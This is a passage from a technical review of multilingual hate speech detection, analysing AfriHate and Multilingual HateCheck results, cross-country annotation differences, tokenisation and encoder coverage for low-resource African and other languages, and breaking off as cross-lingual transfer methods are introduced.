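Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*, measured how much targeted searching changes a sample of Tigrinya YouTube comments. They started with a short list of words linked to abuse, politics, religion and other subjects, then used word vectors to find related terms and expand the list to 8,728 words. They drew 15,000 comments containing these words and another 5,000 at random. Annotators judged 65.2 percent of the labelled comments from the word search to be abusive, compared with 14.3 percent of the random ones. At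 these rates, random sampling would require labelling more than four times as many comments as the word search to find the same number of abusive ones.

Researchers rarely sample at random because of this saving, but attacks that contain none of the listed words then seldom enter the dataset. If the listed words are also much more common in hateful posts than in harmless ones, a classifier can do well by recognising the words alone. A test set collected with the same search will not reveal this problem, because it has the same gaps.

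### What annotator agreement measures

AfriHate's agreement scores run from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu. Muhammad and colleagues used a version of kappa called free-marginal kappa, which assumes that annotators who guess would choose each of the k classes equally often:

κ = (pₒ − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With three classes, a kappa of 0.46 means that two annotators give the same label to 64 percent of posts, and a kappa of 0.81 means that they agree on 87 percent.

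However, assuming that annotators guess each class equally often inflates kappa when one class dominates. In Twi, 84 percent of tweets are abusive, so two annotators who guessed in these proportions would agree 72 percent of the time, not 33 percent. Correcting for this would reduce kappa from 0.75 to roughly 0.40 for Twi and from 0.46 to about 0.37 for Tigrinya. Most of the apparent gap between the two languages therefore comes from the mix of classes.

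Agreement between annotators also depends on how the tweets were selected. Muhammad and colleagues suggest that agreement was high in Kinyarwanda and Twi because people had gathered likely hateful and abusive tweets by hand, and in Hausa and Zulu because of the pre-selection. A tweet that someone has already picked out as hateful is more likely to be a clear case.

### Does the number of hateful examples explain the gaps?

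If labelled data were the main bottleneck, detectors should do best in the languages with the most hateful examples. AfriHate's scores can be used to check this because they come from the same model, fine-tuned separately on each of the dataset's 15 languages. The model, AfroXLMR-76L, is an encoder pretrained on 76 languages, including all 15. These are not the scores of an embedding classifier, but both kinds of detector depend on the same labelled posts.

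Two errors in the published paper affect the comparison, and both were already in the preprint by Muhammad and colleagues. The table of class counts swaps the two Arabic dialects. According to the paper's list of training and test sets and the files released by Muhammad and colleagues, the smaller dataset, with 1,250 tweets, is Algerian. Algerian Arabic therefore has 162 hateful tweets and Moroccan Arabic has 674. For models trained on one language, the table of scores repeats the Igbo figures in the Swahili row, so the true Swahili score for those models is unknown.

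The next table uses the corrected Arabic counts and omits Swahili. Its last column gives the F1 score of a program that flags every post. The calculation assumes that each test set has the same share of hateful posts as the full dataset, or AfriHate's minimum of 100 hateful posts if that is more.

| Language | Hateful posts | Pre-selection | Agreement | F1, hate class | F1 if every post is flagged |
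|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 147 | yes | 0.81 | 68.8 | 24 |
| Yoruba | 150 | no | 0.68 | 6.9 | 22 |
| Algerian Arabic | 162 | no | 0.68 | 27.4 | 47 |
| Xhosa | 210 | yes | 0.62 | 66.2 | 28 |
| Igbo | 251 | yes | 0.80 | 91.2 | 22 |
| Hausa | 343 | yes | 0.75 | 80.5 | 17 |
| Somali | 388 | no | 0.46 | 30.8 | 24 |
| Twi | 443 | yes | 0.75 | 61.4 | 25 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 674 | yes | 0.61 | 67.0 | 25 |
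| Nigerian Pidgin | 1,177 | yes | 0.65 | 52.8 | 20 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1,268 | yes | 0.81 | 80.9 | 42 |
| Amharic | 2,246 | no | 0.63 | 77.3 | 62 |
| Oromo | 2,293 | no | 0.63 | 81.2 | 63 |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | no | 0.46 | 82.6 | 73 |

Languages with more hateful posts in their datasets tend to have higher scores, but the relationship is loose. Across the 14 languages, the rank correlation between the number of hateful posts and the score is 0.50, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Igbo has about a fifth as many hateful posts as Pidgin but scores 38 points higher. Zulu and Yoruba have almost the same number, but their scores are 62 points apart.

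Outside the test sets, there are at most 47 hateful posts in Zulu and 50 in Yoruba. If each test set contains exactly 100 hateful posts, a classifier would get the Zulu score by flagging 57 posts, 54 of them correctly, and the Yoruba score by flagging 16, four of them correctly. GPT-4o, a large language model, scored 53.0 on the Yoruba hateful class with a few examples in its prompt, so at least some of these posts can be recognised.

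Agreement between annotators explains even less of the difference in scores, with a rank correlation of 0.14. Somali and Tigrinya both have an agreement of 0.46, but their scores are 30.8 and 82.6. The Yoruba annotators agreed more often than the Amharic annotators, yet the Yoruba detector almost completely failed.

### How selection affects the scores

Pre-selection and the number of examples together fit the results better than either alone. All eight languages with pre-selection score above 50. Of the six without it, Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya each have more than 2,000 hateful posts and score between 77 and 83, while Yoruba, Algerian Arabic and Somali each have fewer than 400 and score below 31. With only 14 languages, this pattern could be a coincidence, but pre-selection could plausibly raise scores because it favours clear cases, which are easier to learn from. Clear cases are also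 easier to recognise in the test set, so some of the advantage probably comes from an easier test.

A classifier may also score higher when most hate speech has the same kind of target. In the paper's table of targets, 241 of the 253 target labels in Zulu concern ethnicity. In Yoruba, 103 of 249 do, and the rest are spread over politics, religion, gender, disability and other targets. Fifty examples may be enough for a classifier to learn one kind of attack, but too few for six. These numbers are only a rough guide, because both totals are larger than the number of hateful posts.

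The share of hateful posts in a dataset also affects the score directly. In Tigrinya, 58 percent of the tweets are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would score about 73, only about ten points below the trained model's 82.6. In Hausa, flagging everything would score about 17, so the trained model's 80.5 is a much stronger result than the similar score in Tigrinya. The Yoruba and Algerian models did worse than a program that flags everything, because they missed most of the hateful posts.

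Some test posts also appear in the training data, so a model can get them right by memorising them. In the original AfriHate test sets, 1,026 of the 14,250 texts are such posts, according to the documentation for a cleaned copy on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Removing duplicates and overlaps reduced the Zulu test set from 728 posts to 498 and the Igbo one from 821 to 668. These two languages did unexpectedly well with few examples, so their scores may be inflated, though nobody has measured by how much. The Yoruba set lost only four posts. The Hausa, Somali and Tigrinya sets lost none, so this kind of overlap cannot explain Hausa's high score.

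Small test sets also add error. If a detector's recall is 54 percent on 100 hateful posts, it could easily be ten points higher or lower on another 100 from the same source. The scores by class also come from a single training run, and a model trained on 50 examples can perform quite differently from one run to the next. The gap between Zulu and Yoruba is too large to be only sampling error in the test sets, but differences of a few points, such as the one between Xhosa and Zulu, mean little.

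AfriHate's overall scores don't show any of this. For Yoruba, the paper reports an average of 72.4 over five runs of AfroXLMR-76L and calls it macro F1. But the plain average of the three class scores in the single-run table is 57.4. Weighting the classes by their share of the test posts would give about 73, so the overall scores are probably weighted averages. A weighted average can be fairly high even when the detector misses nearly all the hate speech.

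### Why separate datasets cannot rank languages

A score depends on the language, how researchers found the posts, what they counted as hate, how many examples they had and what share of the test set is hateful. When two datasets differ in all these ways, a gap between their scores cannot show that one language is harder than the other.

Tigrinya is a useful check because it has two datasets. AfroXLMR-76L has a macro F1 of 72.3 when fine-tuned on the AfriHate tweets and 85.2 when fine-tuned on the YouTube comments that Gaim and colleagues collected. This 13-point gap is larger than many of the gaps between languages in AfriHate. The language and encoder are the same, but the datasets differ in most other ways. The YouTube dataset has two classes instead of three, which raises the score expected from guessing. It has more than three times as many training posts, and its 900 test comments are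 half abusive and half not. Experts settled the labels of the test comments that the original annotators had disagreed on. The comments are also less uniform in script, since about 30 percent use Latin letters or a mixture of scripts instead of only Ge'ez.

Studies can use the same posts but test different tasks. Sulaiman and Ahmad (2026), in *Hausa Hate Speech Detection*, used AfriHate's 6,644 Hausa tweets but merged the hateful and abusive ones into a single hate class. Only 343 of the 2,679 tweets in that class were originally labelled hateful, so a detector's score on it cannot be compared with the 80.5 in the table above.

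A fair comparison between languages would use posts with the same content, the same labelling rules, and equal amounts of training data. Parallel test suites come closest to providing the first two.

### Multilingual HateCheck

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extends the English HateCheck tests to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. It has 36,582 short test cases, about 70 percent of them hateful. Each language has 25 to 27 tests, and each test checks one ability of a classifier. Some tests contain hate speech, such as threats, slurs or dehumanising comparisons. Others contain harmless sentences that look similar, such as "I don't hate" followed by the name of a group, or a reply that quotes an attack to condemn it.

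Native-speaking experts adapted the cases from English, changing idioms, slurs and target groups to suit each language. The Hindi tests, for example, include attacks on lower-caste people. Most cases come from templates with a slot for the target group, so the sentences are the same for every group in a language. Three native speakers then checked each case against a common definition of hate speech.

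XLM-T is a multilingual encoder with extra pretraining on tweets. After fine-tuning on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts, its macro F1 on test posts from the same three datasets was 84.7 in Spanish, 76.3 in Italian and 73.3 in Portuguese. On the Multilingual HateCheck test suite, the scores were 69.5, 69.6 and 68.5, so the gap between the highest and lowest shrank from about 11 points to about one. This suggests that the higher Spanish score on the first test came from an easier dataset rather than an easier language.

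| Language | Trained on it | F1, hateful cases | F1, harmless cases | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | no | 81.8 | 61.1 | 71.5 |
| Italian | yes | 81.5 | 57.8 | 69.6 |
| Spanish | yes | 79.9 | 59.1 | 69.5 |
| German | no | 82.6 | 55.2 | 68.9 |
| Portuguese | yes | 83.5 | 53.4 | 68.5 |
| French | no | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.6 |
| Dutch | no | 80.1 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Polish | no | 76.1 | 56.4 | 66.2 |
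| Arabic | no | 79.1 | 39.8 | 59.4 |
| Hindi | no | 78.5 | 37.7 | 58.1 |

The scores on hateful cases are high and vary little, but they are weak evidence of skill because 70 percent of the cases are hateful, and flagging everything would give an F1 of about 82. The scores on harmless cases are more informative. In Hindi, the model classified only 40 percent of positive statements about protected groups as harmless, compared with 81 percent in Italian. For replies that quote hate speech to condemn it, the figure was 10 percent in Arabic and 61 percent in Polish, its best language on this test. Fine-tuning on thousands of posts had evidently not taught the model to distinguish hate speech from discussion of it. A platform that used it to remove posts automatically would delete many of the replies that challenge hate speech.

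Scores are clearly lower for Hindi and Arabic than for the other languages. Röttger and colleagues suggest that transfer works less well for languages unlike those in the training data. They note that Mandarin is an exception, perhaps because the encoder's pretraining data contained more of it. The way the test cases are written may also lower scores, since the Hindi cases use Latin letters instead of the usual Devanagari script. The Arabic cases are in the Egyptian dialect, and one of the tests uses an informal spelling in Latin letters and digits.

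Multilingual HateCheck removes many differences between datasets, but not all. Its test cases are not literal translations, and Arabic and Mandarin have some spelling tests of their own, so Röttger and colleagues warn that results in different languages are not strictly comparable. The choice of tests draws on interviews with campaigners in Britain, the United States and Germany. Results on artificial sentences also don't show how often a detector would make each mistake on real posts.

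Most of the ten languages have plenty of text for pretraining, so the suite provides little evidence about languages such as Yoruba or Tigrinya. Later, *SGHateCheck* (2024) covered Singapore's main languages, including Malay and Tamil, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covered low-resource languages of Southeast Asia. To save work, *SGHateCheck* used large language models to translate and paraphrase the test templates. This can weaken the comparison because, as the survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) points out, automatic translation may lose cultural meaning and carry over the assumptions of the majority language. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) adds six multilingual tests to 28 that use only Hindi, and every model it evaluated did very poorly on the multilingual cases.

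### The same posts, labelled in different countries

Using parallel tests means assuming that a sentence hateful in one place is hateful everywhere. Researchers in two studies checked this by showing the same material to people in several countries.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) used only English posts in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, so translation played no part. Five people in each of five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States) labelled 1,580 posts, and the majority in each country decided that country's label for each post. All five countries' labels matched for 56.2 percent of the posts. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 74.0 percent for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7 percent for Australia and Britain. One British comment used "pikey", a slur for Travellers, and the majority in every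 country except Australia labelled it hateful.

People within a country disagree too, so the team also drew random groups of five labels from all the countries combined. Two such groups agreed on about 81 percent of posts, while two countries agreed on 78.8 percent on average. Most of the disagreement would therefore have occurred without any national differences. Nationality matters more for some pairs: Singapore and South Africa agreed seven percentage points less often than the random groups. The researchers examined 400 of the disputed posts and found that sarcasm was the most common source of disagreement, followed by personal opinions on divisive subjects.

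In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) compared languages as well as countries. They translated the captions of 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and native speakers checked the results. At least five people in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then labelled the version in their own language. The Americans considered 51 percent of the memes hateful and the Chinese 63 percent. Labels from two countries matched on 74 percent of the memes on average, compared with 79 percent for random groups of labellers. The lowest agreement was 67 percent, between the United States and India.

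One caption read "just in time for new year in cologne". Germany was the only country where most annotators labelled it hateful, presumably because Germans remembered the sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, which set off a dispute about refugees. Even a perfect translation would not include that background. The team also asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States why annotators in the two countries had disagreed. They attributed only about 5 percent of the disagreements to language errors and most of the rest to differences in social norms, history, stereotypes and attitudes to minorities.

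Both studies chose material on sensitive subjects and aimed for a fairly even mix of hateful and harmless items, so disagreement was much more common than it would be in ordinary traffic, where most posts are plainly harmless. On contested posts, disagreement still limits what a detector can achieve. A detector that matched the American majority on every meme would be only 67 percent accurate by the Indian labels, even if it processed Hindi perfectly.

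Some models lean towards American judgements. Bui and colleagues tested five models that read both images and text. In 42 of the 50 combinations of model, language and input, the output was closest to the American labels. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was 80.6 percent accurate by American labels and 74.7 percent by Singaporean ones. Telling GPT-4 which country to consider made almost no difference.

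## How well the encoder covers the language

Even with equally good labelled data in two languages, a detector can do worse in one because its encoder represents that language less well. A classifier that uses frozen embeddings cannot repair this. The weakness can start in the tokeniser, in pretraining, or in the later training on sentence pairs.

### How a tokeniser splits a sentence

Most entries in a tokeniser's vocabulary are character sequences that were common in the text its developers built it from. Common words in well-represented languages therefore have their own entries. "The boy broke the mirror" consists of common English words, so a typical tokeniser produces five tokens:

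The | boy | broke | the | mirror

The Amharic version, an example from *FIDEL* (Reda and Pinter, 2026), has only three words because Amharic expresses "the" with an ending on the noun. In *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages*, Teklehaymanot, Yadeta and Nejdl (2026) found that XLM-RoBERTa's tokeniser produces an average of 2.07 tokens per Amharic word, so three words would take about six tokens. The English version has about as many tokens, but they are whole words, while most of the Amharic tokens are probably fragments.

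The choice of tokeniser makes a large difference to how many tokens a sentence is split into. *Optimized Text Embedding Models and Benchmarks for Amharic Passage Retrieval* (Mekonnen, Alemneh and de Rijke, 2025) compares two tokenisers on an eight-word Amharic sentence. One built for Amharic produced 12 tokens, while the one used by Arctic Embed 2.0, a multilingual embedding model, produced 19.

In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) measured tokens per word on translations of the same news sentences. The European figures below are averages over the tokenisers of six large language models. The other figures are for XLM-RoBERTa and come from Teklehaymanot and colleagues, who used different texts.

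| Language | Tokenisers | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| English | Six language models | 1.23 |
| Polish | Six language models | 2.25 |
| Ukrainian | Six language models | 2.66 |
| Lithuanian | Six language models | 2.86 |
| Amharic | XLM-RoBERTa | 2.07 |
| Tigrinya | XLM-RoBERTa | 3.13 |

Languages with many word endings tend to have higher token counts. Ukrainian and Polish differ even though their grammar is similar, and Ovcharov attributes the gap partly to a shortage of Ukrainian text in the training data. Tokenisers also split the same word very differently. Google's Gemma 2 splits the Ukrainian for "responsibility" into four pieces (in transliteration, vid | povi | dal | nist), and Alibaba's Qwen3 splits it into nine (v | i | d | pov | i | d | aln | i | st). A large vocabulary does not guarantee fewer pieces. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 both have 128,000 entries, but Llama splits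 this word into four pieces and DeepSeek into eight.

Tokens per word can exaggerate a language's disadvantage, as the Amharic example shows, so comparing whole texts with the same content is fairer. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, did this with 120 passages about debugging code. The Bengali translations needed 1.56 times as many tokens as the English originals with GPT-4o's tokeniser, and up to 4.5 times as many with the Qwen2.5 and Mistral tokenisers.

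Short fragments carry little meaning of their own. A piece like "pov" occurs in many unrelated words, so the encoder's layers must derive a word's meaning from the whole combination of fragments, which they learn to do only from enough text in the language. Static models such as potion have no such layers, so heavy splitting probably harms them more.

Splitting words also increases the number of tokens in a post, though this rarely matters on social media. Muhammad and colleagues limited their encoders to 128 tokens per post. With XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer, that is enough for about 41 words of Tigrinya, which is longer than most tweets.

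### Pretraining text and shared capacity

Encoders learn a language mostly during pretraining, and some languages have far more pretraining text than others. Mekonnen and colleagues used Amharic encoders pretrained on 300 million tokens, compared with 3.3 billion for the original English BERT.

Developers of multilingual encoders can partly compensate by sampling small languages more often. If language l has nₗ lines of text, they can draw it with probability

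pₗ = nₗ^α / Σₖ nₖ^α

where the sum runs over all the languages. With α = 1, a language with a hundredth as much text as another supplies a hundredth as many training examples. With α = 0.5, the value that Teklehaymanot and colleagues used for Amharic and Tigrinya, it supplies a tenth as many. But the encoder then processes each of its lines ten times as often, and repeated text teaches it less than new text would.

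Languages in a multilingual encoder also share one vocabulary and one set of layers. According to *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020), multilingual BERT has far less vocabulary space for each of its 104 languages than a single-language model, and it splits English words the least. XLM-RoBERTa has 250,002 entries for 100 languages, or about 2,500 per language if none were shared. The Turkish encoder in *TabiBERT* (2025) has 50,176 entries, nearly all for Turkish. The same study found that mmBERT, a newer multilingual encoder, splits Turkish words more than Turkish tokenisers do, even though it has 256,000 entries.

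Giving more of the vocabulary to one language leaves less for the others. The tokeniser in *BHARATI* (2026), designed for Indian languages, uses 1.69 tokens per English word, while GPT-2's uses 1.30. Enlarging the vocabulary can also make it less fair. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) tested a method meant to equalise token counts across languages. When the vocabulary grew from 45,000 to 135,000 entries, the gap between English and the Southeast Asian languages in the study widened by 36 percent, because English gained the most from the extra entries.

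Competition within the layers is harder to measure, but encoders for a single language often beat larger multilingual ones. Gaim and colleagues fine-tuned several encoders to detect abuse in their Tigrinya comments:

| Encoder | Pretraining languages | Parameters (millions) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRoBERTa | Tigrinya | 125 | 86.7 |
| AfroXLMR-76L | 76 | 560 | 85.2 |
| AfriBERTa | 11 African | 112 | 83.4 |
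| TiELECTRA | Tigrinya | 14 | 82.3 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 100, without Tigrinya | 279 | 81.1 |

TiELECTRA scored slightly higher than XLM-RoBERTa with a twentieth of the parameters. *CoU-CU-DSG at BLP-2025 Task 1* (Alam, Aziz and Chy, 2025) found a similar pattern in Bengali when classifying comments as one of five types of abuse and hate, or as none of them. BanglaBERT, pretrained mainly on Bengali, had an F1 of 0.716 pooled over all classes, compared with 0.674 for XLM-RoBERTa and 0.663 for MuRIL, an encoder for Indian languages.

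These gaps may reflect competition for capacity, but the encoders were also trained on different amounts and kinds of text. The Tigrinya gaps are fairly small. With 900 test comments, scores of 86.7 and 85.2 are too close to rank the two encoders, and XLM-RoBERTa came within six points of the best encoder without any pretraining on Tigrinya. However, it could learn the language from 12,317 labelled comments during fine-tuning, which a frozen encoder cannot do.

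### Unfamiliar scripts

An encoder is weakest when its vocabulary lacks the language's script. Some tokenisers replace everything they cannot represent with one "unknown" token, so the encoder cannot tell different words apart. Others fall back on bytes, the units in which computers store characters. Mekonnen and colleagues tested gte-modernbert-base, an embedding model built on an English encoder, and its tokeniser produced 13.8 tokens per Amharic word. An Amharic word has nearly five characters on average, and each character takes three bytes, so the tokeniser had split the text almost into single bytes.

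The team then used the model to match news headlines to their articles. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct article always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The model scored 0.019, compared with 0.659 for Arctic Embed 2.0.

### Too few sentence pairs

Encoders such as LaBSE and SONAR also need pairs of translated sentences, which for many languages are scarce and narrow in subject. Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, found that religious text made up 44 percent of the English–Amharic material and 43 percent of the English–Hausa material they took from OPUS-100, a widely used translation collection. Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025), in *AfroXLMR-Social*, also found Tigrinya text labelled as Amharic in the OPUS collections. Pairs like these can teach an encoder to match scripture across languages, but they contain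 little of the slang and insults that a hate speech detector has to handle.

Pairs within one language are easier to obtain. Mekonnen and colleagues built about 45,000 by matching Amharic headlines with their articles, and used most of them to train embedding models on top of Amharic encoders. The best of these models scored 0.775, well above the multilingual models, which the team attributes partly to its tokeniser using only 1.46 tokens per word. But the multilingual models had not been trained on these pairs. When the team trained Arctic Embed 2.0 on them, its score rose from 0.659 to 0.827, higher than the Amharic model's, even though its tokeniser uses about 2.35 tokens per word. Suitable training pairs therefore made more difference than efficient tokenisation, at least for matching news by subject, although Arctic Embed 2.0 may also have benefited from being about five times as large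 as the Amharic model.

### AfriHate's comparison of encoders

AfriHate provides a test on hate speech itself. Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned the same encoders separately on each of its 15 languages. The table shows some of their overall scores, averaged over five runs and probably weighted by class size.

| Language | Training posts | AfriBERTa | AfroXLMR | AfroXLMR-76L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
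| Algerian Arabic | 716 | 30.5 | 61.2 | 53.5 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 3,240 | 67.9 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Tigrinya | 3,547 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| Twi | 2,564 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 76.7 |
| Yoruba | 3,336 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
| Mean of the 14 languages other than Algerian Arabic | | 76.5 | 77.9 | 79.2 |

AfriBERTa's pretraining text contained no Arabic script, and its Algerian score is about what random guessing would achieve with three classes of similar size. AfroXLMR, which extends XLM-RoBERTa with further pretraining on African languages, scores twice as high. The missing script cannot be the only explanation for AfriBERTa's low Algerian score, because the model reaches 67.9 in Moroccan Arabic. The Moroccan training set is more than four times as large as the Algerian one, and some of its posts use Latin letters.

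Results from two other models suggest that the small size of the Algerian dataset lowers scores by itself. AfriTeVa V2, which has a different design, scored 25.3 in Algerian and 76.7 in Moroccan Arabic. AfroXLMR-76L, whose pretraining covered every language in AfriHate, still did worse in Algerian than AfroXLMR. An unfamiliar script and a shortage of labels together probably lowered scores more than either would have alone.

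AfroXLMR scored 74.5 in Tigrinya and 77.2 in Twi without pretraining on either language. AfroXLMR-76L, which was pretrained on both, scored less than two points higher in Tigrinya and half a point lower in Twi. Related languages may have helped with Tigrinya, since XLM-RoBERTa's pretraining included Amharic, which uses the same script and belongs to the same language family. Fine-tuning on thousands of posts also lets an encoder learn many of the words that matter for the task.

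But these scores overstate the encoders' performance. In a single run on Twi, AfroXLMR-76L had an unweighted average F1 of 58.3 across the three classes, but only 22 on neutral posts. Belay and colleagues also fine-tuned AfroXLMR on AfriHate and report a macro F1 of 50.2 for Tigrinya and 46.9 for Twi. The averaging method could explain much of the gap in Twi, but probably not the 24-point gap in Tigrinya.

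The comparison shows that an encoder can fail completely in one language while performing almost normally in others. With a few thousand labelled posts, an encoder can also beat random guessing in a language missing from its pretraining. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining coverage, because the encoders also differ in size, vocabulary and training text. Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned every encoder, so their results do not show how well the encoders' frozen embeddings would work.

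The paper also credits AfriBERTa's African vocabulary for the best result in Yoruba. However, AfriBERTa led AfroXLMR-76L by 0.02 points, and AfriTeVa V2 scored 79.9.

### Do better tokenisers help?

Results are better for languages whose words the tokeniser splits less often, but this may be because both depend on the amount of pretraining text. *LAMB* (2026), a study of encoders for Latin, found a correlation of −0.94 between tokens per word and scores for identifying parts of speech. It notes that the tokenisers with low counts may belong to models whose pretraining text resembled the tests. The study's own encoder split words into more tokens than other Latin encoders and still scored higher.

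Changing the tokeniser of an existing encoder is a more direct test. Teklehaymanot and colleagues added 30,000 pieces in the Ge'ez script, which both Amharic and Tigrinya use, to XLM-RoBERTa's vocabulary. This cut tokens per word by 28 percent in Amharic and 46 percent in Tigrinya. The new pieces all started with the same vector, the average of the existing vectors, so the encoder could not yet tell them apart. Without further pretraining, its accuracy at labelling names in Tigrinya fell from 94.6 to 87.6 percent on the affected words. After pretraining on about 265,000 lines of Amharic and Tigrinya, accuracy rose to 95.7 percent.

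The changes did not help with every task. The task closest to hate speech detection was classifying the sentiment of Amharic tweets, where accuracy was 50.7 percent before the changes and 49.8 percent after, a difference within the variation between runs. The F1 score for finding answers in a text fell by 10 points in Amharic and 18 in Tigrinya. The team did not give the original XLM-RoBERTa the same extra pretraining, so even the improvement on names may not be due to the vocabulary.

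*FIDEL* addresses a deeper problem with the Ge'ez script, which is that an ordinary tokeniser cannot isolate the root of a word. Amharic builds many words by fitting vowels around a root of consonants, so *säbbärä* ("he broke") and *säbabbäru* ("they broke into pieces") share the root s-b-r. But each character stands for a consonant and a vowel together, so changing the vowel changes the character. Reda and Pinter separate the consonants from the vowels before tokenising, then move some of the inflection into markers so that related words share a root. Their most efficient version uses 1.32 tokens per word instead of 1.35. News topic classification improved consistently, but sentiment analysis got worse with the versions that changed the text most. Perhaps the root is enough to identify a topic, while sentiment depends more on the rest of the word.

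Antall and Saha tested whether such improvements come from the roots. They trained small encoders to find names in Amharic text, using either an ordinary tokeniser or one that gives each root its own token. The root tokeniser raised F1 by 9.1 points. When they assigned words to roots at random, keeping the number of tokens the same, F1 was still 4.3 points higher than with the ordinary tokeniser, so nearly half the improvement did not depend on correct roots. They then repeated the experiment with new code and a different way of finding roots. Correct roots again scored almost 5 points higher than random ones, but this time random roots did worse than the ordinary tokeniser.

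None of these experiments tested hate speech detection, and the two that included sentiment analysis found no benefit for that task. A lower token count is therefore weak evidence that an encoder will detect hate speech better.

### Informal spelling, dialect and mixed languages

Social media users often write in ways that rarely appear in pretraining text. Gaim and colleagues found that around 64 percent of the Tigrinya comments they collected contained words in Latin letters, with improvised spellings. A tokeniser that covers the Ge'ez script well does not help with these words, each of which may have several spellings. The paper's main results do not include separate scores for comments in Latin letters or mixed scripts.

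*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found that three language models' tokenisers used between 2.7 and 3.0 tokens per word of Nepali in Latin letters. Converting the text to lower case reduced the counts by 13 to 14 percent, more than the difference between the highest and lowest counts. Muhammad and colleagues made this easy change to AfriHate's Latin-script tweets, but its effect on hate speech detection is unknown. In the Nepali study, Gemma 2 had the lowest token count but the worst results at generating text.

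Spelling also varies within native scripts. Amharic has several letters with the same sound, so writers can spell a word in more than one way. Antall and Saha merged these letters before tokenising, but did not measure how much this helped.

The evidence on dialect is indirect. When Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned AfroXLMR-76L on all 15 languages together, its Algerian Arabic score rose from 53.5 to 63.3, the largest gain of any language. The Moroccan Arabic posts may have helped, because the two dialects are closely related, but the team did not test their effect separately.

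Code-mixed posts, which combine two languages, are the hardest to assess, and the AfriHate paper gives no separate scores for them. The usual methods for collecting text may also remove them. AfriHate's annotators flagged tweets that were not in the target language, and Belay and colleagues sorted their pretraining text by language one sentence at a time. Both steps make sense for a single-language collection, but a sentence that is half Hausa and half English could fail either check.

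### Further pretraining on social media text

Belay and colleagues tried to adapt an encoder to the language of social media. They collected 3.56 million sentences in 14 African languages, about half from X (formerly Twitter) and half from news sites, and removed any that appeared in their test datasets. They continued pretraining AfroXLMR on this unlabeled text to produce AfroXLMR-Social, then fine-tuned both encoders on AfriHate in the same way.

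Average macro F1 over 14 languages rose from 65.2 to 69.8. The next table gives examples, with the number of new pretraining sentences in each language.

| Language | Sentences from X | News sentences | AfroXLMR | AfroXLMR-Social | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 26,560 | 49,591 | 53.4 | 77.9 | +24.5 |
| Xhosa | 0 | 354,959 | 50.9 | 59.2 | +8.3 |
| Oromo | 33,587 | 59,429 | 67.2 | 74.1 | +6.9 |
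| Tigrinya | 167,139 | 45,033 | 50.2 | 55.9 | +5.7 |
| Algerian Arabic | 0 | 0 | 43.4 | 46.0 | +2.6 |
| Hausa | 640,737 | 30,935 | 81.6 | 80.8 | −0.8 |

Eleven languages improved, while Hausa, Somali and Swahili fell by less than a point. Yoruba accounts for more than a third of the total gain, and without it the average improvement is 3.1 points instead of 4.7. The Yoruba gain is also fragile. Further pretraining of AfroXLMR-Social on unlabelled posts from an emotion dataset lowered its Yoruba score to 54.8, close to the original score. Tigrinya fell to 32.7, far below its original score.

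The gains did not rise with the amount of social media text. Hausa had the most sentences from X and did not improve, while Xhosa had none and gained more than eight points. Extra text in the language may therefore have helped as much as the informal style. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed to pretrain another copy of AfroXLMR on the same amount of text from other sources.

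## Detecting hate speech with few or no labels in the target language

Because labelling is costly, developers often try to reuse labels from other languages, usually English, to cover a new language, called the target language. In zero-shot transfer, they train the classifier without any labelled examples from the target language. Few-shot training uses from about ten to a few hundred.

### Three ways to borrow labels

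An embedding classifier can work in a new language if the encoder gives translations similar vectors. Suppose developers trained the logistic regression classifier from the earlier example, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a bias of −0.5, on English posts only. An English attack with the embedding (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) scores 0.67. If the encoder gives the Swahili translation the vector (0.55, 0.2, 0.45), the translation scores 0.65, and the classifier flags it too, without any Swahili labels. In a language that the encoder represents badly, the same attack might have the vector (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and score 0.46, so the classifier would miss it.

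LASER, LaBSE and SONAR were trained on translations, so they should suit this method. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) was pretrained without translation pairs, but fine-tuning it on one language often improves its results in others.

Developers can also use machine translation. They can translate every incoming post into English and run an English detector on it, or translate English training posts into the target language and train a detector on them. The training posts need to be translated only once, whereas incoming posts must be translated for as long as the detector runs.

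Developers who have a few labels in the target language can combine them with labels from other languages. When they fine-tune an encoder, they usually train it on the other languages first and then on the target-language posts. With an embedding classifier, they can put all the posts into one training set.

All these methods assume that a translated attack is still an attack, and that a translated harmless post is still harmless.

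### LASER with 16 to 256 labelled posts

In an early large comparison in 2020, Aluru and colleagues combined 16 sources into datasets for nine languages, totalling 159,753 posts, about 60 percent of them English. They kept only posts labelled hateful or normal. Dropping the merely offensive posts made the task easier, since insults are among the posts that detectors most often confuse with hate.

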